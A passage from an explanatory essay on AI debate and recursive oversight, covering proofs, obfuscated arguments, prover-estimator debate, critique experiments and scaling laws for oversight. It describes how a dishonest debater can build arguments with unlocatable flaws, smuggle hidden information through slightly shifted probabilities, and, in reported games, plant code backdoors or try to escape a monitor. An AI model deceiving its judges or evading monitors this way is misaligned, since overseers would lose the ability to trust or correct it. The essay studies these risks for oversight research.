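For this to work, small errors in the predictions must not add up to a different conclusion. Brown-Cohen and colleagues express this with a number *K*. If every probability in the process changes by at most some small amount, the probability of the final answer changes by less than *K* times that amount. *K* is low for an average over a large survey, but very high for whether the number of "yes" answers is odd or even, because a single changed answer reverses the result. The number of human judgements grows with *K*<sup>2</sup>. It is constant for a given *K*, but the published formula gives about 20 million samples of the disputed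 step at *K* = 1. Proofs like this rarely try to keep such constants small, so the result is better read as a description of how the number of judgements grows than as an estimate of how many would be needed in practice.

Bob also has to find the faulty step, which may mean checking every claim. If each claim rests on *q* sub-claims and the argument is *d* levels deep, there are *q*<sup>*d*</sup> claims at the bottom. The protocol in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, October 2026) does not require Bob to know which sub-claim is false. He can either show that Alice's argument is too fragile or pick a sub-claim at random, with probabilities that depend on the argument's structure.

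Suppose Alice says that 66 of 99 papers, a majority, support some claim. If there is no majority, at most 49 papers support it, so Alice is wrong about at least 17 of her 66. Bob has about a 26% chance of finding one of these errors by picking a paper at random. If Alice had said 50, she might be wrong about only one paper, and Bob's chance would be 2%. In that case Bob shows that one error would overturn the conclusion, and Alice loses for relying on such a fragile argument.

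Li and colleagues measure fragility by fractional block sensitivity, *ρ*. When Bob samples in the best way, his chance of catching a lie at each level is at least 1/*ρ*, so *ρ* is about 4 in the first case and 50 in the second. With *ρ* = 4 and three levels, each run has at least a 1 in 64 chance of catching a false claim, and 300 runs catch it about 99% of the time, even though the argument has 970,299 claims at its lowest level. They also prove that no protocol that treats human judgement as a black box can do fundamentally better. In their protocol, honesty is the best strategy for both sides on each individual question, whereas the guarantee for an earlier protocol, prover-estimator debate, held only on average.

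The drawback is that an honest Alice can lose if the only argument for her true claim is fragile. The claim "This patch rejects every wrong input" is an example, since one exception refutes it, and so is a mathematical proof in which every step is necessary. Li and colleagues think this restriction is reasonable when each step involves fuzzy human judgement, and that seems right, but the restriction rules out many arguments that people would like to check.

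Everyone must also agree in advance on how the sub-claims settle the main claim, for example that the main claim holds if most of the papers are sound. A judge who rejects this link won't accept the conclusion, however the sampling turns out. So these proofs do need the judge to recognise a valid step of reasoning, but before the dispute starts, when neither side is trying to win.

Once arguments have to be robust, the opponent may be unnecessary. Chen and colleagues designed protocols in which a single system proves its answer and the judge spot-checks it. The protocols require that the answer would still hold if a small share of the human judgements behind it changed. If it would hold after changes to any 5% of them, the most efficient version needs on the order of 20 queries. Chen and colleagues suggest making human judgements robust by rephrasing questions or taking a majority vote among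 several people.

### Judges who weigh evidence

The first experiment on debate used a different kind of judge, a small neural network that identified handwritten digits from a few visible pixels. Irving and colleagues ran it in 2018, when language models couldn't yet hold a useful debate, using images from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. Two debaters saw the whole image and each committed to a digit, one honestly and one falsely. They then took turns revealing pixels, and the debater whose digit the judge scored higher won.

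The judge identified 59.4% of the digits from six randomly chosen pixels, but when the debaters chose the six pixels, the honest side won 88.9% of the time. With four pixels, the figures were 48.2% and 85.2%. The test was strict for the honest debater, who had to beat all nine possible lies. The debaters were search algorithms with full access to the judge, so the experiment approximated optimal play and didn't test whether training could produce it.

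Even here, the liar was especially good at passing off a 5 as an 8 or a 4 as a 9, probably because the debaters could reveal only inked pixels. An honest debater could not show the blank space where an 8 would have had ink.

This judge had to respond to evidence, but it read no prose, and the debaters couldn't lie about a pixel. The experiment shows that competition can select informative evidence for a judge that scores it reasonably well, but not how a judge would handle a misleading paragraph.

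Kovařík and Carey (2019) turned the pixel game into a general model in *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*. Their judge starts with a prior belief, updates it correctly on each revealed fact, and hears at most 2*N* facts, *N* from each side. If the answer depends on at most *N* facts, debate finds the truth, because either debater can reveal everything relevant alone. With fewer rounds, the result can be badly wrong. Suppose the question is whether an even number of ten switches are on, each switch is equally likely to be on or off, and the debaters can reveal only eight. Even a judge who reasons perfectly will still be at 50% at the end.

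The judge in the PSPACE proof needs no view on the main question, while Kovařík and Carey's judge must update on evidence about that question and have time to hear enough of it. Ordinary prose debates, where the judge gives a verdict on the whole exchange, look more like the second case.

### Is it harder to lie than to refute a lie?

In the prime example, lying cannot succeed because every false total contains a smaller false claim, and Bob always knows which one it is. It is less clear whether lying is also harder in realistic debates.

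Irving and colleagues had some informal evidence from a game with human players. Two people see a photograph of a cat or a dog and argue about which it is before a judge who can't see it. Each may reveal one pixel. In one example, Alice truthfully points out the cat's green eye, and Bob, who has to claim it's a dog, says the green is a blade of grass. Alice replies that if it were grass, there would also be green at the top or bottom of a thin rectangle around that spot. Bob now needs another lie that fits both the first one and the picture. Irving and colleagues report that lying was extremely difficult among people who knew how to play, but they hadn't yet run a formal experiment.

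The digit experiment suggests that the rules matter a great deal. The honest side's win rate with four pixels fell from 85.2% to 59.7% when the liar didn't have to commit to a false digit in advance and so could change the story as the evidence came in.

Doubly-efficient debate makes the premise precise by showing that an honest debater with limited computing power can beat a liar with unlimited computing power. But this covers only tasks with a transcript that people could check in principle. On other tasks, a false argument can be easy to produce and extremely hard to refute, a problem known as obfuscated arguments. Chen and colleagues also object that debate needs two systems of equal ability, at least one of which has an incentive to be truthful. Using the same model for both sides, as Irving and colleagues suggest, does more to equalize ability than to give either side an incentive to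 be truthful.

The premise is also partly about the judge. When Irving and colleagues compare debate with a related method, they state the assumption as lying being harder than arguing against a lie *given a human judge*. A refutation doesn't help Bob win if the judge doesn't recognise it. Almost any judge will do when the dispute ends with whether 15 is prime, but when it ends with a question that needs judgement, whether lying is harder depends on how that judge responds to reasons.

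### Where real debates depart from the model

Many disputes do end with such a question. In the Django debate, no smaller claim settles what the developers wanted. Debaters may also stop narrowing too early because they agree on a premise that the judge rejects. Irving and colleagues propose checking for these problems by asking for the judge's opinion after each statement. If it still changes back and forth over the last few statements, the debate hasn't reached anything the judge can reliably decide.

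Human error is another difference. Brown-Cohen and colleagues' 2024 protocol allows for raters who disagree at random, but they leave open what happens when raters are wrong about particular kinds of question. A debater could seek out those questions, as Alice did with 91.

Real judges usually also read the whole transcript, which can affect them even when the verdict is correct. Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026), in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, point out that a debater can often choose which true claims to present, how to frame them and in what order. They show how this could work in the doubly-efficient protocol, where Alice's probabilities only have to be approximately right. Alice can slightly raise or lower each one to convey something about an unrelated matter and still win the debate. Each change conveys very little, but the total information can grow in proportion to the number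 of rounds. Their analysis involves no human readers, so it doesn't show that people would notice or act on the hints.

Finally, the proofs assume that debaters play perfectly. Trained debaters will only come close, and their skills may not be stable. Irving and colleagues describe a possible cycle in which both debaters learn to be honest, then forget how to expose lies because they no longer meet any. The first debater to start lying again would then beat the other.

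A debater who rarely makes mistakes can still lose a long debate, even when the judge makes none. Suppose a false claim takes 20 splits to reach the bottom, only one half is false each time, and Bob picks the false half 95% of the time. If he picks a true half even once, Alice can tell the truth from then on and win. Bob therefore exposes the lie in only about 36% of debates.

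## What if nobody in the debate can find the flaw in an argument?

If a false claim is split in half 20 times and a debater has to guess which half is false each time, the debater will expose the lie in fewer than one in a million debates. A debater can be certain that the claim is false and still have to guess, because knowing that a conclusion is wrong doesn't always reveal where the argument fails. Debaters with unlimited computing power would avoid this problem, but it soon appeared in experiments with people.

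### Debates about physics

In *Writeup*, Barnes, Christiano and colleagues describe debates they ran at OpenAI in the second half of 2019, with people standing in for the AI systems. The questions came from a book of physics puzzles, such as what happens to the water level when a floating ice cube with a large air bubble in it melts. Only the debaters understood the physics. One debater honestly defended the right answer, and the other defended a wrong one by any means available. The researchers wanted judges to be right more than 90% of the time after at most ten minutes of reading. Free-form debates didn't work reliably, even when clever and motivated judges spent about an hour on them.

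One reason was that debaters evaded questions. When an honest debater asked whether an answer would still hold if the ice varied in density, the opponent asked what "varying" meant and added a new question. So the researchers divided the debate into rounds. In each round, the debaters make a few short claims and object to each other's, and the next round is about one disputed claim. Whoever wins the last round wins the debate.

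But short claims are often ambiguous. One dishonest debater argued that when the air escapes from an iceberg, the iceberg sinks lower and its displacement increases, so the water spills over. If "the iceberg" means only the ice, its displacement does increase, but this doesn't make the water spill. If it includes the air, an increase would make the water spill, but its displacement doesn't increase. The debater used whichever meaning supported the step being challenged.

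The remedy was cross-examination, in which Bob may question a copy of Alice saved at the moment she made a claim. The copy has no record of which part of the argument Bob attacked later, so it can't choose the meaning that best avoids his attack. If its answers are consistent, Bob attacks the step that is false under the meaning they give. If they aren't, he shows the judge the contradiction. Developers can save a copy of a model but not of a person, so one version for human players used a teammate who had seen only the earlier part of the debate. In theory, cross-examination extends what ideal debaters can settle from PSPACE to NEXP, a class that includes problems whose proofs are exponentially long.

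Other rules dealt with other tactics:

| Problem | Rule |
|---|---|
| Each claim is true, but together they suggest something false | Debaters may also dispute whether the claims support the answer |
| A debater keeps returning to the same question | Choosing the next topic costs a little of the debater's score |
| A debater says 99.99% when 98% is honest, and looks better 98% of the time | Debaters earn points for accurate probabilities, not for winning |
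| Two claims are each plausible but can't both be true | Bob estimates the later claim on the assumption that the earlier one is true |

None of these rules is enough when the honest debater doesn't know which step to attack. Cross-examination can establish exactly what Alice meant by each step, but it won't reveal the false step if she doesn't know which one it is either.

### How to build an argument with a hidden flaw

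In 2020, Barnes and Christiano reported in *Debate update* that dishonest debaters could often produce obfuscated arguments, which are long arguments for a false conclusion, with a flaw that neither the judge nor the opponent can locate. A debater can build one without knowing where the flaw is.

Suppose she has to defend a false statement F. She picks a related statement A that is about 50% likely to be true, and claims both that A is true and that if A is true then F is true. Exactly one of these claims is false. If A is true, the second claim is false, because F is false. If A is false, the first claim is false, and the second is true because logicians count an "if" statement as true whenever its condition is false. Bob knows that F is false but can't say which claim is wrong, because he doesn't know whether A is true.

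Alice can then defend each claim in the same way with a new uncertain statement. After seven rounds there are 128 claims, exactly one of which is false, and each looks more than 99% likely to be true.

Barnes and Christiano also give an example with RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that is the product of two large primes. Quick tests can show, without finding its factors, that the number isn't prime. If Alice insists that it is prime, she can pick a number X and claim that there is no factor below X and none above it. Bob knows that at least one of these claims is false. But if he could always tell which claim to attack, he could keep narrowing the range until he had a factor, and no known method can find one in a reasonable time.

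They don't think this trick would defeat debate, since Bob might persuade the judge that a flaw in the proof behind his quick test would be much easier to find than a factor. The physics questions worried them more because, as far as they could tell, they could construct a convincing obfuscated argument for every one they studied. A reader later asked whether other experts could find the flaws, but nobody had tested this systematically. It was also unclear how much the tactic added to ordinary evasion in free-form debates. So there is good evidence that such arguments exist outside cryptography, but weak evidence about how often a trained debater would find them.

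### What the judge can conclude

Suppose an argument has 100 steps, all of which have to be true for the conclusion to follow. If one step is false and nobody has any idea which, each looks 99% likely to be true. A judge who checks one step at random has a 1% chance of finding the flaw, and would have to check 90 steps for a 90% chance.

The judge could multiply the probabilities instead. If the steps were independent, the chance that all 100 are true would be 0.99<sup>100</sup>, or about 37%. So a judge who accepts each step because it is very likely true ends up believing a conclusion that is probably false.

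Even 37% is too high in this case. Bob knows that Alice's argument contains a false step, so for him the probability that every step is true is zero. But his reasons for knowing this may have nothing to do with her argument, and he can say only that any particular step is 99% likely to be true.

Now suppose that Alice is right and all 100 steps are true. A dishonest Bob can still claim that one step is false and that he doesn't know which. If the judge checks a random step, it will hold up 100% of the time if the argument is sound and 99% of the time if one step is false. By Bayes' rule, a judge who began at even odds and saw the step hold up should be 50.25% confident that the argument is sound.

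A judge who follows every plausible step accepts both arguments. Distrusting long arguments doesn't solve this, because the judge then rejects both. Responding to reasons doesn't help the judge tell the arguments apart, because the reasons look almost the same. Bob's failure to find a flaw would be good evidence for Alice's argument if the judge knew that he would have found any flaw it had. But as Barnes and Christiano define the problem, the honest debater can't establish this. The debater may not know it, or may know it only from experience that they can't put into an argument.

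Small errors by the judge make the problem worse. In some of the honest physics arguments, the judge often had to be at least 99% sure about a single step to side with the honest debater. Barnes and Christiano thought this requirement was probably unreasonable.

They concluded that we can trust an argument only if random checking would reveal its flaws, either because it is small or because it stays correct unless it has many flaws. In complexity theory terms, debaters with limited computing power can establish only what lies in MA, which is roughly NP with a judge who can also make random checks. They believed that many important decisions couldn't be justified this way. For example, an expert may be rightly confident because of patterns learned from many cases, but have no short argument that a layperson could check.

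### Prover-estimator debate

In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025), Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues responded by changing who has to find the mistake. Under the earlier rules, Alice's argument stands unless Bob finds a flaw in it. In their protocol, Bob (the estimator) only estimates how likely each claim is to be true, and Alice (the prover) has to find a flaw in his estimates.

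1. Alice says whether the main claim is true. Bob gives a probability that it is true, and Alice earns a small reward in proportion to the probability he gives her answer.
2. Alice says whether Bob's probability is too low, too high or about right, and breaks the claim into subclaims.
3. Bob gives probabilities for the subclaims, including how they depend on one another.
4. A rule that everyone accepted in advance turns these into a probability for the claim above. If it differs from Bob's earlier figure in the direction Alice predicted, Bob pays her in proportion to the difference. If it differs in the other direction, she pays him.
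5. Alice chooses a subclaim, and steps 2 to 4 repeat for that subclaim.
6. At the bottom, a human judge rules on one claim, and the debaters settle the difference between the ruling and Bob's last probability in the same way.

These payments are averages because the protocol uses some random draws. The stakes grow by a factor of *ρ* each round, so the final ruling counts most.

Suppose 66 of 99 studies support a drug, and Alice claims that most of them do. With *ρ* = 4 and one level of subclaims, the stakes are 1/16 for the opening, 1/4 for the check on Bob's consistency and 1 for the judge's ruling. An honest Bob agrees with Alice and loses 1/16 to her.

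A dishonest Bob says the probability is zero and receives no penalty at first. If he then admits that the 66 studies are sound, his estimates contradict his opening figure and he receives a penalty of 1/4. To avoid that contradiction, he has to claim that 17 of the 66 are flawed without saying which, so he gives each a 74% chance of being sound. Alice picks any one of them, the judge confirms that it's sound, and Bob receives a penalty of 0.26. Either way, his penalty for lying is at least four times the penalty for telling the truth.

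If Alice uses the false 100-step argument, Bob can defeat it without finding the flaw. He gives the main claim a probability of zero and says that exactly one step is false, with all steps equally likely, so each has a 99% chance of being true. These probabilities are consistent, so he incurs no penalty. Alice has to pick a step, and the best she can do is guess. If she says that Bob's 99% is too low, she gains 0.01 in 99 cases out of 100 and loses 0.99 in the other, which averages zero.

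Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove the general result that Bob always has a strategy that needs only moderately more computation than Alice's and, averaged over many questions, leaves her almost no reward for lying. The computation this strategy needs grows exponentially with the number of subclaims in a round, so a 100-step argument would have to be divided across several levels with a few subclaims each.

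As in the earlier proofs, the human judge rules on only one small claim. Bob's probabilities now express the doubt that a sensible judge should have about a long argument, and Bob loses reward if he exaggerates that doubt.

### When true arguments lose

The protocol rewards Bob for lying when all 100 steps are true. He can give the same estimates as before, with zero for the conclusion and 99% for each step. Alice picks a step, the judge confirms it, and Bob loses only 0.01 to her. He would have lost 1/16 if he had been honest.

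Brown-Cohen and colleagues exclude such cases by assuming that honest arguments are stable. An argument is *ρ*-stable if reversing each subclaim with probability at most *ε* reverses the conclusion with probability at most *ρε*. In the drug example, *ρ* is about 4. For a proof that needs all 100 of its steps, *ρ* is 100, because a 1% chance of error in each step can make the conclusion certain to be false. Setting *ρ* = 100 in the protocol would restore Bob's incentive to be honest, but it would reduce Alice's reward for a true answer to 1/10,000, which is a very weak training signal.

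Alice needs only one stable argument for her answer and can choose which to present, but she has to know whether each of its subclaims is true. If she can't find a stable argument, a true claim may lose, though she still gains almost nothing by lying. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore say stability is necessary for usefulness but not for safety. They suggest debaters could handle mathematical claims separately, with computer-checked formal proofs.

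The definition of stability has had to be revised. An earlier preprint defined it in terms of conditional probabilities, and its main theorem contained an error, which Brown-Cohen and colleagues corrected in a version published in July 2026. The later protocol by Li and colleagues covers the same class of problems, so it doesn't help with the 100-step proof either.

Brown-Cohen and Irving (2025), in *Prover-Estimator Debate*, explain that one way to make an argument stable is to support its basic claims with enough independent evidence. But they ask whether a human judge who sees three pieces of evidence could tell if they are independent. Ten studies that all use the same faulty data set are little better than one, and the judge might need a good argument to notice that they share it.

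### Replies and a first test

Beth Barnes replied to Brown-Cohen and Irving that she admired the technical work but didn't think it should change many minds about whether obfuscated arguments are a problem. She wrote that the protocol rules out any argument in which errors can accumulate, so it doesn't solve the examples from 2020. Jacob Pfau, who has worked on debate with Irving, asked whether the guarantee against dishonest provers wasn't significant progress. Barnes answered that she had always seen the difficulty as telling honest arguments from obfuscated ones, since anyone can avoid being fooled by ignoring every argument that might be obfuscated.

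Barnes is clearly right about the 100-step argument, because Bob can give the same estimates whether it is true or false. But the protocol does accept some long arguments, such as the one about the drug, when they rest on plenty of evidence. It also changes the likely mistake with fragile arguments from accepting false ones to rejecting true ones, which is an improvement when acting on a false claim does more harm than missing a true one.

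Another reader asked what happens when Alice knows where the flaw is and Bob doesn't. In the false 100-step argument, she could pick the bad step, say Bob's 99% is too high, and earn 0.99 for an argument she knew was false. Irving replied that the theory assumes both debaters have the same knowledge and abilities, for example because they are the same model and Bob can see Alice's reasoning. He didn't expect the protocol to work if Alice were a much stronger model. He also accepted that systematic bias in the human judges could break the scheme.

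Another difficulty is how Bob learns to give good estimates. The proof shows that good estimates exist by describing how to construct them, but the construction requires the true answers, so nobody can carry it out. Training would have to find them some other way.

Guan and Hou (2026) tried this in *When Debate Fails* with small Llama models, mostly one with a billion parameters, on questions about long passages of text. Stronger models stood in for the human judge. Bob learned from their verdicts on the subclaims, while Alice learned by reinforcement from the outcome of the debates. Bob's accuracy stayed around 60%. Alice's rewards were mostly negative, and her behaviour hardly changed from the original model's. Models with three and eight billion parameters did no better. In a sample debate, Alice's subclaims had little to do with the claim they were meant to support, and Bob gave nearly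 all of them a probability close to 50%.

Guan and Hou attribute their results to a mismatch between the incentives in the theory and what models can learn from this kind of training, though they say the results don't refute the protocol. Since Alice barely learned anything, the experiment is weak evidence about how those incentives would affect a more capable model. The debates were also shallow, and the experiment didn't measure obfuscation, so the protocol's main purpose remains untested.

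## Does recursive critique need persuadable evaluators at every level?

A debate has one judge, while recursive reward modelling has an evaluator at every level, whose verdicts train the helper for the next. If an early evaluator dismisses a good objection, the harm can go beyond one wrong reward, because the next helper may never learn to raise it. So someone at every level has to respond to sound objections, though the systems being trained don't have to. Extra evaluators can make up for some of an evaluator's lapses.

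### How the levels fit together

Leike and colleagues designed the scheme for work that people can't evaluate unaided, because it is very technical, like machine code, or because its effects may take years to appear, as with a new gene released into an ecosystem. A person judges each new agent with help from the one before, so *A*<sub>1</sub> helps the person judge *A*<sub>2</sub>.

The person gives the verdict, but a helper can look up background information, summarise large amounts of data, solve a sub-problem the person assigns it, or even interpret the inner workings of the system being evaluated.

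Leike and colleagues compare this to a company where managers evaluate only their own staff, with help from other teams. If everyone is competent, the company can do work that no single person in it could do or even evaluate. The comparison also suggests how this could fail, since a chief executive may never hear of a fault that two managers in a row thought unimportant.

The levels don't have to be trained one after another. Leike and colleagues think it might make more sense in practice to train all the agents together, so that each learns on the kind of work it will encounter. The agents might be copies of one model.

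Leike and colleagues use research papers to illustrate their premise that evaluating work is easier than doing it. Writing an excellent paper takes expertise and a lot of effort, but reviewers routinely judge papers.

Even where evaluating work is easier than producing it, evaluation may still be too hard for the person who has to do it, such as an engineer reviewing a rewritten database layer. The helpers are meant to make the review manageable, but the engineer then has to evaluate their help too.

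Leike and colleagues suggest asking one agent to divide the evaluation into parts and another to point out any parts that are missing, so that the help covers everything that matters. The engineer then has one more kind of objection to judge.

"Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling: a research direction" describes recursive reward modelling as a form of iterated amplification, a broader idea that Paul Christiano and others proposed. In basic amplification, a person answers a hard question by splitting it into easier ones and giving those to copies of the current model. The next model learns to imitate the answers that the person and the copies reach together, and the cycle repeats. In recursive reward modelling, the agent learns from grades instead of imitating answers, so it can find solutions that nobody could have demonstrated. Both methods need someone to notice when a helper's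 contribution is wrong.

### One objection, three levels

Take the Django filter again, and suppose that *A*<sub>1</sub> lists awkward inputs, *A*<sub>2</sub> reviews patches, and *A*<sub>3</sub> rewrites the whole database layer. If all goes well, this is what happens to the objection about the integer 1:

1. *A*<sub>1</sub> lists 1 as an input worth testing. The engineer runs it, sees it get through, and gives the list a high grade. *A*<sub>1</sub> learns to list such inputs.
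2. *A*<sub>2</sub> reviews a patch and calls it complete, but *A*<sub>1</sub>'s list includes 1. The engineer tries it and gives the review a low grade. *A*<sub>2</sub> learns to report this kind of hole.
3. *A*<sub>3</sub>'s rewritten filter lets 1 through. *A*<sub>2</sub> reports it and the engineer gives the rewrite a low grade. *A*<sub>3</sub> learns to close the hole.

At level 2, the engineer might ignore the objection, perhaps because the list has fifty entries or because it seems unlikely that anyone would pass an integer. The engineer might also accept a bad reply to it. For example, *A*<sub>2</sub>'s review might contain the false claim that an earlier line already turns integers into booleans, and the engineer might believe it and drop the objection.

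Either way, *A*<sub>2</sub> gets a high grade for a review that missed a bug, and training makes such reviews more likely. When *A*<sub>3</sub>'s rewrite arrives, *A*<sub>2</sub> doesn't mention the integer 1, so the engineer has no criticism to consider, even if they would be willing to listen by then.

False alarms can spread in the same way. If *A*<sub>1</sub> wrongly reports that the text "False" gets through, and the engineer marks down a review for leaving this out, *A*<sub>2</sub> learns to report a bug that doesn't exist. *A*<sub>3</sub> may then lose reward for correct code.

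Only the engineer has to weigh arguments in this version. But if *A*<sub>2</sub> reads *A*<sub>1</sub>'s list and decides which items to pass on, *A*<sub>2</sub> is also an evaluator and can lose an objection in the same ways the engineer can.

### How many objections survive

Suppose an objection reaches the next level only if the current evaluator heeds it, and that each evaluator heeds 90% of sound objections, independently of the others. After five levels, 0.9<sup>5</sup> or about 59% of the sound objections are left. The table shows how quickly this changes with the evaluators' quality and the number of levels:

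| Sound objections heeded at each level | Left after 3 levels | After 5 | After 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 51% | 33% | 11% |
| 90% | 73% | 59% | 35% |
| 99% | 97% | 95% | 90% |

To keep 90% of sound objections over five levels, each evaluator would have to heed about 98% of them.

Unsound objections disappear much faster. If each level wrongly accepts 20% of them, only about one in 3,000 gets through all five levels. A chain in which any level can drop an objection therefore removes almost all false alarms, but it also loses many valid warnings.

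Redundancy can help a lot. If each level has two evaluators and passes an objection on when either of them heeds it, 99% of sound objections survive each level and 95% survive five levels. Two separate five-level chains use the same ten evaluators but preserve only 83%, because an objection is lost from a chain as soon as one evaluator fails to heed it.

However, two evaluators also accept more unsound objections, 36% at each level compared with 20% for one. Three evaluators deciding by majority vote do better than one on both sound and unsound objections. They accept 97% of sound objections and 10% of unsound ones at each level, and 87% of sound objections survive five levels.

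All of this assumes that evaluators make their mistakes independently. They could instead be copies of one model that all ignore the same 10% of sound objections, such as any about how Python treats integers. In that case, 90% of sound objections survive five levels, rather than 59%, but the other 10% never survive, however many copies we add. A model can also learn in training to produce work with flaws of that kind, because such work gets full reward every time.

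Leike and colleagues ask whether errors accumulate, and suggest using ensembles of agents and training agents to look for mistakes. If the errors stay bounded, they say, one could argue by induction that the whole chain is sound, as in a proof about the natural numbers. An ensemble of near-identical agents probably wouldn't keep the errors bounded. The 59% figure may be too pessimistic, though, because a later helper might rediscover a lost objection.

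### What model-written critiques added

In 2022, Saunders and colleagues at OpenAI tested a single level of this kind of help, using language models far weaker than today's. They trained a model on human-written critiques of short summaries, then showed its critiques to people looking for flaws in new summaries. Writers had deliberately hidden a flaw in some of these summaries. People with the model's critiques found the hidden flaw 45% of the time, compared with 27% for people without them.

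The critiques also changed people's verdicts. Without critiques, people found something to criticise in 54% of the model's own summaries and rated them 5.6 out of 7 on average. With them, people criticised 78% and the average rating fell to 4.9.

Assistance didn't make reviewers more discerning, though. The writers who had hidden the flaws judged 71% of assisted reviewers' critiques valid, compared with 73% of unassisted reviewers' critiques. So assisted reviewers reported more real flaws per summary (0.96, compared with 0.62 without assistance), but they must also have reported more false ones (roughly 0.39, compared with 0.23).

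A critic has to state an objection before anyone can heed it. Saunders and colleagues compared how well models could recognise flawed answers with how well they could describe the flaws. Their results suggest that even large models recognised some flawed answers without explaining to a person what was wrong. Larger models wrote more helpful critiques, even of their own answers, which were harder to fault. But the study found no clear sign that their critiques were catching up with their ability to recognise flaws.

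This gap further reduces the share of objections that survive each level. If a helper states only 80% of the flaws it notices and the evaluator heeds 90% of those, each level preserves 72% of the objections and five levels preserve 19%. More open-minded evaluators can't recover the objections that helpers leave unstated.

Two years later, McAleese and colleagues had stronger models. They ran their critic on a large set of ChatGPT training examples that a first reviewer had rated flawless. When the critic reported a problem, a person reviewed the answer with the critique, and in 24% of these cases found a problem that substantially lowered the rating. Second reviewers without a critique gave similarly poor ratings to only 6% of the "flawless" answers they reviewed. The researchers had trained the critic on code, but most of these tasks didn't involve code. The reviewers who saw critiques had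 no list of known flaws to check them against, so some may have believed a false report.

Critics that reported more problems caught more real bugs but also reported more that didn't exist. McAleese and colleagues could adjust this balance by generating 28 critiques of each answer and choosing the one with the highest reward-model score after adding a bonus for each problem listed. A larger bonus favours longer lists. They didn't know which balance would be best for training, because testing each one would mean repeating the whole training process.

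The best setting presumably depends on who reads the list, since a long list is useful to an evaluator who tests every claim, but a few reliable items are better for one who believes them all. McAleese and colleagues called critique only the first step of recursive reward modelling and didn't know whether it could support further steps.

### Critiques of critiques

Wen, Lou and colleagues (2025) did try further steps in *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing*. They hypothesized that judging a critique is easier than writing one, and that judging a critique of critiques is easier still.

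In their procedure, two participants each answer a multiple-choice question and explain their reasoning. A critic reads both answers and gives their own answer with reasons. A second-level critic reads two of these critiques along with the original answers and does the same, and a third-level critic reads two second-level critiques. Critics may reject everything they have read, unlike a debate judge who must pick a winner.

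Wen and colleagues tested recursive critique with 32 graduates judging each other, the graduates judging AI models, and models judging themselves. The table gives the percentage of right answers at each level. For people judging models, the first column gives the percentage people got right on their own.

| Who judges whom, and on what | Answer | Critique | Second level | Third level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
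| People judging people, English | 49.1 | 58.1 | 60.9 | 67.2 |
| People judging people, mathematics | 66.3 | 82.5 | 90.6 | 93.8 |
| People judging Qwen2.5-7B, mathematics | 43.8 | 53.1 | 56.3 | 54.7 |
| People judging Qwen2.5-72B, mathematics | 43.8 | 68.8 | 70.3 | 65.6 |
| People judging Qwen2.5-7B, English | 34.4 | 59.4 | 67.2 | 64.1 |
| People judging Qwen2.5-72B, English | 34.4 | 67.2 | 64.1 | 71.9 |
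| Qwen2.5-14B judging itself, hard mathematics | 31.7 | 34.6 | 35.2 | 35.9 |
| Qwen2.5-14B judging itself, hard factual questions | 25.7 | 39.6 | 37.9 | 38.7 |
| Gemma 2 9B judging itself, hard factual questions | 24.7 | 40.0 | 34.7 | 37.3 |

When people judged people, accuracy rose at every level, and it also rose in three other tests that stopped at the second level. The improvement over a single answer was large, but much of it came from having more people look at the question. One second-level critique draws on the work of five people, so Wen and colleagues compared it with a majority vote among three first-level critics, which takes about as much work. The second-level critic was 0 to 4 points more accurate than the vote, a difference of fewer than three questions on a 64-question test.

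For the tests of people judging AI, Wen and colleagues chose subjects in which the models did better than the people. In 10 of 12 comparisons, the critics were more accurate than the model outputs they had read, by up to 8.6 points, so they weren't simply deferring to the model. But extra levels didn't help consistently. In three of the four settings, the third level was worse than the second, and in the other setting, the second was worse than the first. If these tests also had 64 questions, each drop amounts to one to three questions, which could easily be chance.

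The models gained less from judging themselves. Across five sets of questions, they mostly struggled to produce critiques that beat their initial answers. The table shows results for hard questions, which each model had answered correctly in one to six of ten attempts. Choosing questions that a model did badly on makes its next attempt look better, so the table probably exaggerates the rise in the first step.

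Wen and colleagues compared the critics' accuracy according to whether the two answers they read were right. Qwen2.5-14B's critique was right 98% of the time when both answers were right and 1% of the time when both were wrong. When only one was right, the critique was right 56% of the time, little better than picking an answer at random. Gemma's first-level critic abandoned the right answer in 36% of the cases where both answers were right. Its third-level critic did so in only 7%, but it also recovered from two wrong answers only 3% of the time.

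These critics relied more on agreement than on reasons. The same model had written both answers and the critique, so all three probably often shared a mistake, which the critique would then miss. In the human experiments, different people worked on each question, so one person could catch what another had missed. Wen and colleagues recommend training models to identify decisive errors and keeping their critiques diverse. However, the tests with people and with models used different questions, so we can't tell from the comparison how much shared mistakes matter. The self-critiquing models in the table were also small ones from 2024.

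Every critic in these experiments could reread the question, so a critic at one level could recover an objection lost at the previous level. An engineer who can't read the whole database layer won't always be able to do the same.

### Chains of overseers

Recursive reward modelling often requires a weaker system to help oversee a stronger one. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, estimated how well this works as the difference in ability grows. They had language models play overseer and opponent in four games:

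- **Mafia.** Five villagers discuss which player is secretly eliminating them, then vote.
- **Debate.** A judge reads a three-round debate and picks an answer.
- **Backdoor Code.** The overseer looks for hidden harmful behaviour that the opponent has added to a program.
- **Wargames.** A monitor tries to stop an AI from escaping a fictional company, in a simulation that a third model narrates.

They rated the players on the Elo scale used in chess, where a 400-point lead means 10-to-1 odds of winning. They measured a model's general ability by its rating on Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare models' answers.

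When the opponent was 400 points above the overseer in general ability, the estimated success rates for oversight were 51.7% in Debate, 13.5% in Mafia, 10.0% in Backdoor Code and 9.4% in Wargames. Debate's rate is barely above chance, since a judge guessing at random would be right 50% of the time. More encouragingly, more capable judges did better in Debate, while more capable debaters were no better at beating the judge.

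These estimates already include the best number of intermediate overseers. In this setup, a trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one, which is then trusted to oversee a still stronger one. Every step has to succeed, so the success rates multiply, just as they do for objections. Each added step makes the individual contests more even but creates another chance to fail.

In an invented example that uses their formula, an overseer beats an equally capable opponent 95% of the time, both sides improve at the same rate, and the final system is 800 points above the first overseer.

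| Steps | Gap at each step | Success at each step | Success of the whole chain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 800 points | 16% | 16% |
| 2 | 400 points | 66% | 43% |
| 4 | 200 points | 86% | 54% |
| 8 | 100 points | 91% | 49% |

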